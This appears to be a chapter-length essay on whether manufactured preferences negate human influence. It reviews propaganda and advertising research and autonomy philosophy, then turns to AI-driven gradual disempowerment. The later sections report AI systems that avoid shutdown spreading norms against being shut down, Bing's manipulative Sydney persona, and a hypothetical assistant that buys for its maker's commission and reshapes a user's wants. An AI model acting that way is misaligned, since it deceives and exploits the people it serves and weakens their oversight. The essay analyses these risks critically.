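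Ending a monopoly on information doesn't necessarily undo its effects. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for eighteen months and gave some of them free software to bypass the state's internet controls. Nearly half of those who received it never used it, and the others spent almost no time on foreign news. Chen and Yang then offered some students small rewards for answering quizzes about stories in foreign newspapers. These students began reading the news and kept reading after the rewards stopped. They became more sceptical of the government, learned more about events the censors had hidden, and changed some of their plans.

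The censors had kept information from these students and had also benefited from their lack of interest in it. A few months of encouragement were enough to give the students a taste for it. This doesn't show that the censors created the indifference, since plenty of people in countries with a free press don't read foreign news either. The students also attended good universities and may have been easier to interest than most people, and much of what Chen and Yang recorded was attitudes and intentions.

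### Growing up inside a message

Studies have found the longest-lasting effects in people exposed to state propaganda as children or for most of their lives. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which a representative sample of Germans answered questions about Jews. Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. The share who gave extreme answers to a whole series of questions was two to three times the share in the whole population. By then the regime had been gone for half a century, and West German schools and newspapers had taught the opposite for decades.

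Children of that time heard the anti-Semitic message in school, in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and at the cinema. A comparison of birth years cannot show which of these mattered, or rule out the effects of other things that happened to the same children, such as bombing and the loss of their fathers. However, the increase was largest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, and it is hard to see why the effects of bombing would follow that pattern. Even in the most affected generation, committed anti-Semites were a minority.

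A reform in China gives a cleaner comparison over a shorter time. Between 2004 and 2010, provinces introduced new secondary-school textbooks at different times, and government documents set out which attitudes the books should encourage. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had started school just before their province changed textbooks and some just after. Those who had used the new books thought better of the way China is governed, had a different idea of what democracy means, and were more sceptical of free markets. The reform did not change every attitude the government had hoped it would, and the evidence that it changed students' behaviour was mixed.

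The old textbooks had come from the same state, so Cantoni and his co-authors measured the difference between two official messages. The effect of official schooling as a whole could be much larger. Their survey also covered only students at one of the country's most selective universities, who were good at remembering what their textbooks said.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)*, studied the effect of a whole economic system, which is closer to what Bowles had in mind than to propaganda. They used surveys taken several years after reunification in 1990 to compare how much East and West Germans wanted the state to provide for people who were ill, old or unemployed. East Germans wanted more from the state, even after allowing for differences in income and other reasons of self-interest. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.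 It was also closing, and they calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

Their study relies on East and West Germans having been alike before the country was divided. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) casts doubt on this. The areas that became East Germany already had a larger working class and differed in other ways before the war. Around three million people then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked communism most had the strongest reason to go. Some of the gap may therefore reflect earlier regional differences and who chose to leave. These factors explain less well why the gap kept closing after 1990.

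### What large effects have in common

The states that changed people's attitudes most controlled the schools or the airwaves, reached people when they were young, and kept at it for years. Brand managers and campaign organisers can do none of these things. But because these conditions often occur together, comparing Nazi schools with American canvassers cannot show which mattered, and comparisons within a single study are more useful.

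The best evidence is that persuasion depends on prior beliefs. In both German studies of anti-Semitism, the message worked best where people were already inclined to accept it, and radio propaganda backfired where they were not. Kalla and Broockman's exceptions fit this too, since the voters a campaign could move were the ones who already disagreed with the candidate about something.

Age probably matters, because older Germans had lived through the same twelve years of Nazi rule as the schoolchildren but were less anti-Semitic afterward. Length of exposure also seems to matter, because the oldest East Germans had changed most, even though many were already adults when the communists took power. So people can change late in life if the pressure lasts for decades.

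The effect of controlling the channel is harder to isolate. The reversal on German radio shows that it matters who is broadcasting, but the government of the day controlled political broadcasts both before and after January 1933. Opponents can offset a campaign only if people listen to them, and the Chinese students had a way around the censors but mostly ignored it until somebody paid them to look.

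None of these researchers found a population that wanted whatever its rulers chose. They did find rulers who used and strengthened beliefs people already held. Of the three readings of the objection's first premise, this evidence supports the one in which interested parties bend people's wants, sometimes a long way, and counts against the one in which they determine those wants.

### Change that reaches everyone at once

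All these studies compare people who received more of a message with people who received less. If a message reaches everyone at the same time and works slowly, there is no less-exposed group to use for comparison.

Suppose advertising as a whole raised every American's idea of a decent standard of living by a quarter of one per cent a year. After forty years, people would want about a tenth more than they otherwise would have. Shapiro and colleagues' method would remove this effect along with every other nationwide change from month to month. Ashley and colleagues' method would also miss it, because they forecast changes in spending from one quarter to the next, and a steady rise looks like ordinary growth. They say in a footnote that their techniques suit short-run effects and would not detect slow cultural change.

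Randomised experiments also miss any effect that advertising has on a whole society. The control groups in the Yahoo experiments were not shown the ads being tested, but they lived among neighbours who had seen commercials all their lives. The experiments therefore neither refute nor support Galbraith's claim, and the change he described may not have happened, since nobody could have detected it.

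Researchers can better judge what changes people's wants when something new reaches some places earlier than others. *The Role of Television in Household Debt* (Baker and George, 2010) compares American households that got access to television early, around 1950, with those that got it later. Households with early access were more likely to borrow to buy household goods. Molinari and Turino cite this as support for their account of people who work more in order to spend more. But television also brought programmes that showed well-furnished living rooms, so some families may have bought furniture because of the programmes rather than the advertisements.

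The same difficulty affects what researchers call prior beliefs. In a German district that voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914, preachers, pamphleteers and politicians had shaped opinion for generations. A study of the Nazi period has to treat the resulting opinions as simply what people there already thought.

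## Whether it matters where a preference came from

Everyone's tastes and opinions have a history, as the votes in those German districts did, though usually a less ugly one. The objection that people never drove society assumes that when the economy, the media or the state has produced a want, a person who acts on it exerts no influence of her own. Measurements of persuasion can show how strongly a system has shaped a want, but they cannot show that this assumption is true. That depends on what makes a want somebody's own, which philosophers discuss as a question of autonomy, or self-government.

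In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman grants that nobody has a will "blossoming out of nowhere". He and others therefore try to distinguish the influences that leave a person's wants their own from those that don't. A single case makes their answers easier to compare. *Autonomy and Manipulation* (Aylsworth, 2020) describes a desire for Coca-Cola that advertisements have produced by linking the drink with youthful exuberance, without the drinker being aware of the link. Suppose a man with this desire buys a bottle most afternoons.

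### Approving of one's desires

Harry Frankfurt observed in a 1971 article that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug, want not to act on the craving, and take the drug anyway. Gerald Dworkin held a similar view, and many writers have drawn from both the idea that a desire is a person's own when it agrees with her second-order desires.

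On this view, how a cola drinker came to like cola makes no difference to whether the desire is his own. It is his own if he is content to like cola, and less fully his if he is trying to lose weight and wishes he could stop thinking about cola.

The view fits the unhappy addict, but it takes the approval itself for granted. A second-order desire has causes too, and if it counts only when a third-order desire supports it, the series never ends. An advertiser may also have produced both the desire and the approval of it. The philosopher Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising promotes an uncritical acceptance of consumer life as a whole, which would explain why people who examine their particular wants find nothing wrong with them. The cola drinker's contentment would then be another effect of advertising. Requiring all of a person's desires to fit together doesn't solve the problem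 either. Christman points out that conditioning could give someone a coherent set of desires, and that she might go on to develop her whole life along the lines her conditioners laid down.

### Accepting how a desire arose

Christman looks at the past instead. By his test, a desire is a person's own if three things are true:

1. She did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended.
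2. Her lack of resistance does not come from anything that inhibits her from reflecting on herself.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Applying this to the cola drinker would mean showing him the commercials again and explaining what the agency was doing. Aylsworth thinks that a person in this position would repudiate the desire, since he could not rationally endorse the association behind it. Some people would, but others would not mind, because they had always known that commercials show happy people holding bottles, and they like the taste. By Christman's test, the second group's desire is their own and the first group's is not, though the same campaign produced both. Christman accepts this kind of result. He says that for any method of forming desires a critic names, he can imagine a person who would want her choices formed that way, and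 that it would be wrong to call her unfree for choosing unconventional means.

A story in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives a strong reason to consider how people came to have their values. Ann, a philosophy professor, works all hours because she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values other things more, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth then works as hard as Ann and approves of it just as warmly. The two women now have the same structure of desires, yet it seems clear that only Ann is living by her own values. Mele argues that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't get rid of in practice.

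The story also causes trouble for Christman. If Beth learned what the dean had done, she might thank him, since she would be judging his conduct by the values he had chosen for her. Christman could reply that brainwashing inhibits reflection, but the dean might have left her powers of reflection intact and changed only what she cares about. (Replying to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that he had concentrated too narrowly on desires, and extended his account to values and character traits.)

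Like the brainwashing, the cola campaign gets past the man's judgment. But it reached him in small doses over years, while he had every opportunity to notice that the drink was sweet, cheap or bad for his teeth, and he can give it up. By Mele's standard, this is much closer to ordinary influence than to what happened to Beth.

### The dispute over persuasive advertising

Philosophers of business had already debated cases like the cola drinker's in the 1980s. Robert Arrington defended persuasive advertising in 1982, and Roger Crisp attacked it in 1987. Aylsworth reports that they argued over the same four questions: whether the desire is autonomous, whether the choice is rational, whether the choice is free, and whether the advertiser controls the buyer.

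Arrington used the test of approval. He said he fully accepted most of the desires that advertising gave him, and his evidence was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". Crisp answered that most people also have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated, so any desire they were manipulated into conflicts with at least one of their other desires. He added that a desire can't be rational if it came from techniques the person cannot accept. Here Crisp in effect adopted Christman's approach, because whether someone manipulated a buyer is a fact about the past.

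Crisp's treatment of free choice is less convincing. He says that choosing means weighing reasons, and that a buyer can't weigh a reason he isn't conscious of, so persuasive advertising removes "the very conditions of choice". But the cola drinker can still weigh his thirst, the price and the sugar, even if another of his reasons stays hidden. In the study of 288 American grocery brands, shoppers responded far more strongly to prices than to television advertising, so they were evidently weighing price. People rarely know all their reasons for anything, so if one hidden reason ruled out choice, hardly anyone would ever have chosen a job or a spouse.

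Arrington held that an advertiser controls a buyer only if it ensures that every condition necessary for the purchase is in place. Crisp imagined an evil genius who makes someone dance a jig by exploiting a desire the victim already has. The genius plainly controls the dancer, though he did not create everything the dance required, so Arrington's definition is too narrow. It doesn't follow that a soft-drink company has comparable power.

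Aylsworth thinks Crisp and his allies condemn too much, and illustrates this with three invented people. Maya gets her news from social media sites, which stoke her unconscious fears until she buys things she does not need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of opinions, but keeps returning to the same few partisan outlets. The site detects his unconscious wish for sex appeal and shows him advertisements that subtly suggest well-read people have more of it, and he starts reading more widely. Samantha asks a hypnotist to help her stop smoking and does not mind how he does it.

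All three come to want something in a way that bypasses their reason, so on Crisp's account someone has wronged each of them. Aylsworth finds this implausible for Samantha and possibly for Ricardo. By Christman's test the cases differ, because Maya would have resisted if she had known what the sites were doing, while Ricardo and Samantha might not have. Ricardo might instead find any such manipulation repugnant, but Aylsworth's argument requires only that he might accept it. His best real example is an American court case in which tobacco companies fought graphic warning labels, and the judges objected that the images were "crafted to evoke a strong emotional response". If engaging people's emotions were always wrong, the companies would have had a good moral case against the labels.

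Aylsworth still condemns most current advertising because he thinks consumers would not accept another party's profit as a reason for manipulating their desires. His argument depends on how consumers would react, and he cites no survey of them. People routinely put up with a waiter who makes the dessert sound irresistible, though they know he is trying to sell it. They would probably object more to an advertiser who didn't care whether the product suited them at all, and Aylsworth mentions that kind of indifference too.

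### Wants that fit what is on offer

People's wants can also change without persuasion, when something they wanted turns out to be out of reach. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot get at some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this kind of preference adaptive, because a person forms it by adjusting to the options she has. He used the term only for changes people don't notice, and called deliberate changes character planning.

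Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that real cases of adaptive preference are rarer than they look. A fox who still believes the grapes are sweet but goes off to find another dinner has only settled for second best. Enoch also describes a teenager who would most like to compose great music, would next prefer philosophy, and finds out that she isn't talented enough for music. She can become a philosopher without any of her preferences changing. She has an adaptive preference only if she comes to believe that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer.

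Enoch argues that when there is something wrong with how a preference changed, the fault lies in the kind of reason behind the change. A man offered a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even has a reason to get himself to believe it, but the money is not evidence about the stars. Similarly, it hurts to go on wanting grapes that are out of reach, but the pain is not evidence about how they taste. Enoch concludes that many adaptive preferences are irrational in one respect. He doesn't think this makes them any less the person's own, and he adds that adapting may be an important way for people living under oppression to survive.

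Others doubt that adaptation is a fault. Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. Dale Dorsey (2017) called them a red herring, arguing that if an adaptive preference is troubling, something other than the adapting must explain why. Eftekhari replies in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) that some of them involve a peculiar error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. The fox might make this mistake if he kept saying that he wanted good fruit, but now meant by "good" whatever grew low on the wall.

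Enoch's hardest example suggests that Dorsey is largely right. In some very conservative societies, women go hungry so that their husbands and sons can have more food than they need. Enoch imagines a woman who approves of this wholeheartedly and has no conflicting desire. Frankfurt would have to call her preference her own, and Enoch thinks Christman would too, once the oppression had gone deep enough to shape her reflection. Enoch rejects this and proposes that a preference is not fully a person's own if an injustice against her has shaped it in the appropriate way. On this view, the woman's preference is troubling because of the injustice, and a preference adapted to circumstances without injustice can still be a person's own. The fox's preference is his own, but it would not have been if he had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had taken them away.

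Enoch's test depends heavily on the words "in the appropriate way". He describes a man whose kidnapper locks him for years in a room with a piano, and who still loves playing it after his release. The injustice is part of the history of the man's taste, but Enoch thinks the taste is his own, because it has nothing to do with the confinement having been unjust. He admits that he can't say exactly how this case differs from those in which the injustice does matter. His test also requires a view about what justice demands, which reopens part of the dispute over who may say what people's real interests are, though he thinks clear injustices will settle many cases. The cola drinker's preference passes the test, since it is hard to say what right of his the company violated unless the commercials lied to him.

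Adapting to what is available can reduce people's influence, whether or not it is a fault. If a town's buses stop running at seven, some residents may stay in and wish they could go out, while others come to feel that evenings are for staying in. Ticket sales are the same either way, because there is no later bus to buy a ticket for. But the contented residents will not write to the council or vote for a candidate who promises later buses. By Kulveit and colleagues' definition, the town's buses are better aligned with its people than the same buses would be if everybody complained.

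### Teaching, manipulation and the charge of proving too much

A woman who drinks coffee because her parents did still affects what the café sells, so the fact that society helped cause a preference can't by itself support the objection. If it could, advertising managers and censors would have no influence either, and critics couldn't complain that US Steel got its way in Gary, since society helped cause its executives' preferences too.

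The dispute about advertising contains a smaller version of this charge. Andrew Sneddon argued in 2001 that advertising damages people's capacity to rethink their whole idea of a good life, by closing them off from other ways of living. Anne Cunningham replied in 2003 that, by this standard, simply being Catholic would undermine a person's autonomy. Aylsworth thinks this overstates Sneddon's point, because a person can hold a creed and still be autonomous if she came to hold it autonomously. That is a fair answer, but it means that a critic of advertising has to say which ways of acquiring an outlook are acceptable, and it is difficult to do so without condemning schools, which, as Hayek pointed out, deliberately give children a taste for novels.

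In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines an attempt to influence someone's choice as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage her capacity for reflection and deliberation. A warning sign about deer on a remote road is not manipulative, a subliminal advertisement is, and a vivid sales talk about a mortgage is somewhere in between. This test works fairly well for adults, but much of the teaching of small children doesn't engage their reflection. Parents use songs and praise to get a child to brush her teeth, and she learns her first language without deliberation.

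It may be better to ask whether the influence depends on the person not understanding it, and whether it leaves her less able to change her mind. Either is a sign of manipulation. Bernays wanted the idea of a music room to strike the piano buyer as his own, and the effect might not have lasted if the buyer had known about Bernays's part in it. A parent, by contrast, can tell a grown daughter how he got her to brush her teeth, and she will go on brushing them. The Nazi schools did not hide what they taught or who was teaching it, so the first test alone would not have condemned them. But the regime also kept other views from their pupils and punished dissent. A girl who learns to read from a government primer can then read the government's critics, as long as she can get hold of their work.

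By these standards most teaching is not manipulation, though some is. Teaching the same catechism is closer to manipulation where asking questions is dangerous than in a town with a library and a rival church. Both signs come in degrees, and so does autonomy in Enoch's account. He allows that a person can later make a preference her own even if injustice shaped it, perhaps by understanding how she came by it and endorsing it. Someone brought up on official textbooks can do that only if she has a chance to learn what they left out.

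### Wants that are one's own and wants that have effects

All these tests concern whether a preference is authentic, meaning that it is the person's own. They don't establish whether it is effective, meaning that things would have gone differently without it.

Samantha, an example of Aylsworth's, regrets ever having started to smoke and rejects the process that gave her the desire. If she has smoked a pack a day for twenty years, she has bought 7,300 packs. Farmers planted tobacco, a factory made it into cigarettes and a government collected the tax because she and people like her kept buying. So her craving affected what other people did, though neither Frankfurt nor Christman would call it authentic. Her wish to stop was her own by any of these accounts, but it didn't change what she bought during those twenty years.

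Enoch draws a related distinction between two values that people call autonomy. A person has sovereignty over something if she has the last word about it, and nonalienation if her own deep commitments determine it. The woman who goes hungry has the last word about what she eats, but on his view her commitment to eating less is not clearly her own. Her sovereignty may cover only her own meals, so it does not show that she has any effect on how her society shares out food.

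The objection depends mainly on whether a seller or ruler can set people's preferences at will, and authenticity does not settle this. Customers of the coffee chain that can make people crave whatever is cheapest might learn exactly how it does this and not mind. Their cravings would then pass Christman's test, though the chain would still decide what they drink. Conversely, a man who has left the religion of his childhood may reject the way it taught him to loathe pork and still be unable to eat it. His loathing is not his own by Christman's test, but the butcher still loses a sale every week and can do very little about it.

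Ricardo's case shows that a person can influence their own preferences even when someone else deliberately shapes them. The site made him want to read more widely, by a method he knew nothing about, but it did so because he had asked for a wider range of opinions. If he had asked for more sport, a site run on the same principle would have steered him towards reading about sport.

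## AI-shaped preferences as a continuation or as a new loss

Ricardo kept some control over what he read because the site that manipulated him was working from his own request. An AI system that advises people, sells to them and picks their news may or may not work from their requests, and people who worry about AI disagree about how much of its influence on preferences would be new. On the continuation view, AI extends the shaping of preferences that markets, media and states already did. On the new-loss view, it removes something that earlier shaping left in place.

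### Two versions of the continuation view

Both versions appear in a short exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) asked how people could permanently lose control even if engineers knew how to build AI systems that always shut down when asked. GideonF defined permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to meaningfully influence the direction of civilisation.

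David Manheim replied that this implies a loss of control people have now, and that nobody had said what that control is. In the most extreme sense, people have control if whatever humanity unanimously chooses happens. He thought people already lack control in weaker senses. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a particular company to turn off a data centre, they can't reliably make it happen, because laws and procedures protect the company. So critics could reasonably say that disempowerment is nothing new, and that AI speeds it up only in the way any concentration of wealth or power does.

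David Krueger, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, Duvenaud and others, disagreed that AI has had little to do with the concentration of power over the last couple of years, or over a longer period if one includes other technologies that model people and "help turn money into influence". He said he was more in the "continuation" camp than Duvenaud, whom he expected to stress that things change once humans become redundant. Manheim answered that the trend was a couple of decades old at most, unless one counted technology in general. Krueger roughly agreed, but suggested that algorithmic trading and marketing were older examples.

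Krueger and the critic Manheim describes can therefore agree that AI continues an older pattern, yet draw opposite lessons from it. The critic thinks people had little control to lose, while Krueger thinks they have been losing control for some time and AI makes it worse.

Manheim's example measures how fast a majority can get one particular thing, which is a demanding standard. The laws that stop a majority from closing one company's data centre also stop it from closing an unpopular newspaper, and many citizens want them for that reason. A majority that wants something for years can often elect people who will change the law. The example shows that people's control is slow and partial, but they could still lose it.

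Krueger's version describes a trend, so it can be compared with the record. If firms had become steadily better at turning money into influence, advertising should have become more effective. Shapiro and colleagues instead found that television advertising for American grocery brands had less than half the average effect measured in cable experiments in the 1980s. The brands and methods differed, so this doesn't prove a decline, and the comparison doesn't cover lobbying or firms that use customer data in other ways. But it doesn't support the idea that sellers were gaining influence over people's wants before AI arrived.

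### Life when nobody needs you

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because they needed them. Another reason, he added, is that freedom, private property and self-determination proved the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If AI can do all the work, he argued, states will no longer have this reason to treat people well.

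Duvenaud says that human control over states is already very weak, and that the whole process is in a sense "business as usual", since economic and cultural forces already push societies towards outcomes that nobody would endorse. One of his examples is clickbait, which viewers regret watching. Producers know what they are making, but one who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. Duvenaud expects AI to strengthen forces like this and to remove some of the safeguards against them. He could accept nearly everything Krueger says about the past and still think that losing the safeguards matters more.

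The objection that preferences are manufactured does little to weaken this part of the case, because states and firms need people's work regardless of what they have taught people to want. If AI ends that need, people lose something real even if advertisers created all their preferences.

How much people lose depends on how much protection they got from being needed. Duvenaud mentions North Korea as a country whose people have almost no say, but North Korea needs its farmers and soldiers too. So his argument has to rest on the narrower claim that rich modern economies have needed people who are educated and free to move about. AI could end that need well before it could replace every farmer.

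### Ideas that can spread without followers

Duvenaud credits the cultural part of the argument to Jan Kulveit. The definition of alignment in *Gradual Disempowerment* is weakest here, because a culture helps form the preferences it is judged by. Kulveit and colleagues accept this in a footnote, but hold that we can still judge how a culture affects people's welfare. For example, if sleeping four hours a night became fashionable, people would become ill even if they were proud of it.

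This answer works well for harms that a doctor could recognise. It works less well if people come to value friendship less and solitude more but stay healthy. It also shifts the subject from influence to welfare, and a new culture could be good for people who had played no part in making it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would change how ideas spread. Until now, ideas have spread only through people who believe them and pass them on, which has limited how much harm they could do to those people. A belief spreads if each follower recruits more than one other on average. With invented numbers for illustration, if each follower wins over 0.3 people a year and stays for 20 years on average, each recruits six others. If the belief were just as attractive but ruined people, so that they dropped out after two years, each would recruit only 0.6 others and the belief would die out.

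If machines can also win over m people a year, whether or not any followers are left, the number of followers settles at

N = m / (1/L − b)

With m = 100,000, L = 2 and b = 0.3, this is 100,000 / 0.2, or 500,000 people holding the belief at any time. The belief is as harmful as before, but it now ruins 250,000 people every year.

The old limit was never very strict. Tobacco spread for centuries because most smokers live long enough for many teenagers to see them smoking. Duvenaud's example of a belief that failed is that of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, believed in no violence and no sex. But the Cathars also faced a crusade and the Inquisition, so their disappearance is weak evidence about the effects of celibacy. Duvenaud adds that the limit has been weakening because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture. He cites the economist Robin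 Hanson's worry that culture now drifts with nobody controlling it. This supports Krueger's position, since it means that part of the safeguard was failing before AI.

A defender of the continuation view could add that television stations have been winning people over for decades, so m is not new either. The best reply is that a broadcaster in 1960 needed writers, presenters and technicians, and any of them could object, leak or resign. A message that disgusted all of them would have had trouble getting on the air. An owner with a capable AI system would need far fewer people to agree with him.

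Duvenaud also imagines AI systems that talk mostly to each other and develop their own norms. GideonF suggests this could go wrong because AI systems that avoid being shut down last longer and contribute more to the culture, which might favour the idea that nobody should shut them down. This is speculation, but it extends the earlier reasoning from people to machines. Ideas that spread through people can't be too bad for them, but that limit wouldn't apply to ideas that spread through machines.

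Kulveit and colleagues also expect habits to change faster. Societies adapt to harmful habits, as many did to smoking, but that took doctors and governments decades. If AI systems can invent and test new habits much faster than people can learn what the old ones did to them, the response will always come too late.

### Losses that people don't notice

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous area in which people could lose influence, because the loss is "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering. But they judge their culture by values they got from it, so when AI changes those values, they may feel no loss. Sahoo calls it "memetic capture" when AI systems gradually take over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until people can no longer recognise that this has happened.

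Sahoo describes three ways AI could shape preferences. It can produce the stories, songs and analysis that people used to produce, it can choose what reaches whom, and it can replace the people someone talks things over with. Sahoo considers the last the most profound, because people work out what they value partly by arguing with friends, teachers and partners.

The idea that a loss can keep people from noticing it is much older than AI, and both Marcuse and Lukes relied on it. Lukes looked for such losses by comparing people with similar people elsewhere, as with Gary and East Chicago. If people in most countries came to rely on the same few AI systems for news and advice, researchers would struggle to find an unaffected group for comparison. In this respect, the loss would be harder to detect than those Marcuse and Lukes described.

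Sahoo's main example is Sydney, an emotional and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Within weeks, journalists and users had published the conversations, making them available as training data for later AI models. Sahoo reports that researchers could easily prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour, and concludes that the AI training loop had spread the persona without human help. But people did much of the work. Users coaxed the persona out, reporters wrote about it because readers were fascinated, and researchers went looking for it in other models. The case is better evidence that a persona can spread quickly than that culture no longer needs people.

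Sahoo's proposal for measuring the problem is more useful, because it doesn't depend on asking people whether they feel a loss. One part of it is the share of social time that people spend with other people:

share = time with people / (time with people + time with AI)

Someone who spends 20 hours a week talking to friends and family and 5 talking to a chatbot scores 0.8, the share of their conversation time spent with people. If a country's average fell from 0.95 to 0.6 in ten years, something important would have changed, even if everyone was content. Other parts of the measure would track how much of what people read and watch comes from human authors, how many decisions about what to promote are made by people, and how varied AI output is.

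A falling score would show that AI was displacing people, but not that anyone was worse off or that people hadn't chosen the change. Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies to decide what is acceptable, but concedes that an assembly might choose the changes that the index counts as disempowerment, and calls this "a genuine tension without clean resolution". Lukes had the same difficulty with the contented resident of Gary.

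### When sellers can change the yardstick

Economists have started to ask what happens to their standard results if AI systems can change what buyers want. Under the first theorem of welfare economics, markets are efficient if they cover everything people care about, and buyers take prices as given and always want a little more of something. Efficient here means that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Elija Perrier points out that the theorem takes buyers' preferences as given, and argues in *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) that satisfying a preference somebody else has induced is not equivalent to satisfying one a person formed for herself.

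Perrier also considers AI systems that choose on somebody's behalf, and measures how far such a delegate departs from the person it acts for by

D = U − W

where U is how highly the delegate's objective rates an outcome and W is how good the outcome is for the person. For example, a woman asks an assistant to buy a coffee machine. Allowing for the price, a plain one is worth 8 to her and a branded one 6. The assistant's maker earns a commission on the branded one, so the assistant's objective rates the plain one 7 and the branded one 9. It buys the branded machine, D is 3, and she is 2 worse off than she could have been.

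But the assistant could also talk her into admiring the brand. If she comes to value the branded machine at 9, and we take her new valuation as W, then D falls to zero even though neither the machine nor the assistant's motives have improved. Perrier's rule that induced and self-formed preferences are not treated as equal matters because, without it, the easiest way to make a delegate faithful would be to change what the person wants.

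Perrier (2026) calls this problem a "manipulation externality" in *Post-AGI Economies*, a companion paper on the second welfare theorem. It occurs when one party changes how another party's preferences form, in a way that alters what she would choose from what she can afford, and nobody has anticipated the change, priced it, compensated her for it or made rules about it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome through some set of prices and transfers, which is the usual reason for thinking that it can redistribute money and leave the rest to markets. But after a government has worked out how much money a pensioner needs to live as she wishes, a seller might change what she wants.

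Economists usually deal with an external harm by putting a price on it. If a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing, they can use the neighbour's own preferences to measure the harm and set a tax to match. When someone manipulates the neighbour's preferences, that measure changes too, and Perrier thinks this makes manipulation a different kind of problem.

Perrier's definition of the externality is general enough to include the soap advertisers of 1958, and Dixit and Norman met the same difficulty in choosing between old and new tastes. The externality is therefore not new, but the gap between manipulators and regulators could be. By Perrier's definition, a superintelligent economy contains at least one AI system whose abilities substantially exceed the ability of institutions to check and respond to it. An official who can review a thousand advertisements a year might be able to police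 television, but not a system that writes a different message for each of a million customers.

Perrier counts a change in preferences as benign if it comes from public information or from the person's own "admissible" learning. Much depends on what counts as "admissible", which raises the same problem that troubled critics of advertising, how to tell teaching from manipulation. Perrier proves theorems about the conditions under which markets would still work well, but does not estimate how likely AI systems are to break them.

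Keyun Ruan goes further in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), arguing that AI could become very good at satisfying wants that it has itself induced, intensified or narrowed, so that people's choices would no longer be good evidence of how well they are doing. Ruan would instead judge an economy by whether it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, which includes their health, agency, relationships and security. This fills a gap left by Kulveit and colleagues' footnote by giving a way to judge welfare that doesn't change whenever preferences do.

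Ruan's theory has the usual drawback that somebody must decide what flourishing means. Ruan accepts that it needs a legitimate procedure for this and leaves quantifying it to later work. The measure does include people's agency, so a society that kept everyone healthy but gave them no say would score lower. But it would score lower on only one part of the measure, whereas Duvenaud and his co-authors think that losing influence puts all the other parts at risk.

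### Why anyone pays to persuade

Firms and parties spend heavily on persuasion, which could be a sign that people have power, since nobody would pay to change the mind of someone whose money, vote and labour made no difference. If so, manufactured wants would show that human choices still drive society, nearly the opposite of what the objection concludes.

The argument is right that those who shape people's choices need those choices. A smuggler bribes a customs officer because the officer could stop him. But the bribe doesn't show that the officer is stopping anything, and how much the officer can get from the smuggler depends on how easily he can be fooled.

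Suppose a party in a town needs another 1,000 votes. The voters it needs want an evening bus service, which would cost the party's donors $30,000. If persuading each voter to care about something else costs $50, the campaign would cost $50,000, so the party does better to promise the bus. If AI reduces the cost to $1 a voter, the campaign costs $1,000, so the party runs it and the voters don't get the bus. The party still needs their votes just as much, but the most they can get from it is roughly what it would cost to change what they want.

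*Polarization by Design* (2025) models a related case. In each period, an elite (a powerful group) wants one of two policies and needs majority support for it. The elite can shift public opinion at a cost, but opinion changes slowly and the elite isn't sure which policy it will want in future. If 52% of the public support a policy, the elite can reverse the majority later by winning over about 3% of people. If 80% support it, the elite must win over more than 30%. An elite that may change its mind therefore gains from an almost evenly divided public, and the model predicts that cheaper persuasion will divide the public faster. Public preferences become, in the paper's phrase, "something closer to a choice variable for elites".

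The elite in this model always needs a majority, so it would go on paying for persuasion. That spending would not prove that the people hold power, because the majority would want whatever the elite had last decided on. A real elite usually has opponents, though. If the other party in the town can also win voters over for $1 each, neither party can rely on keeping them, and the offer of a bus might still decide the election.

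People would lose their leverage in a different way if nobody needed them. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, raised the objection that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings, who once had absolute power, became figureheads. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" about why people couldn't keep collecting a small share forever. His examples are better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they lose their income, since he thinks the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

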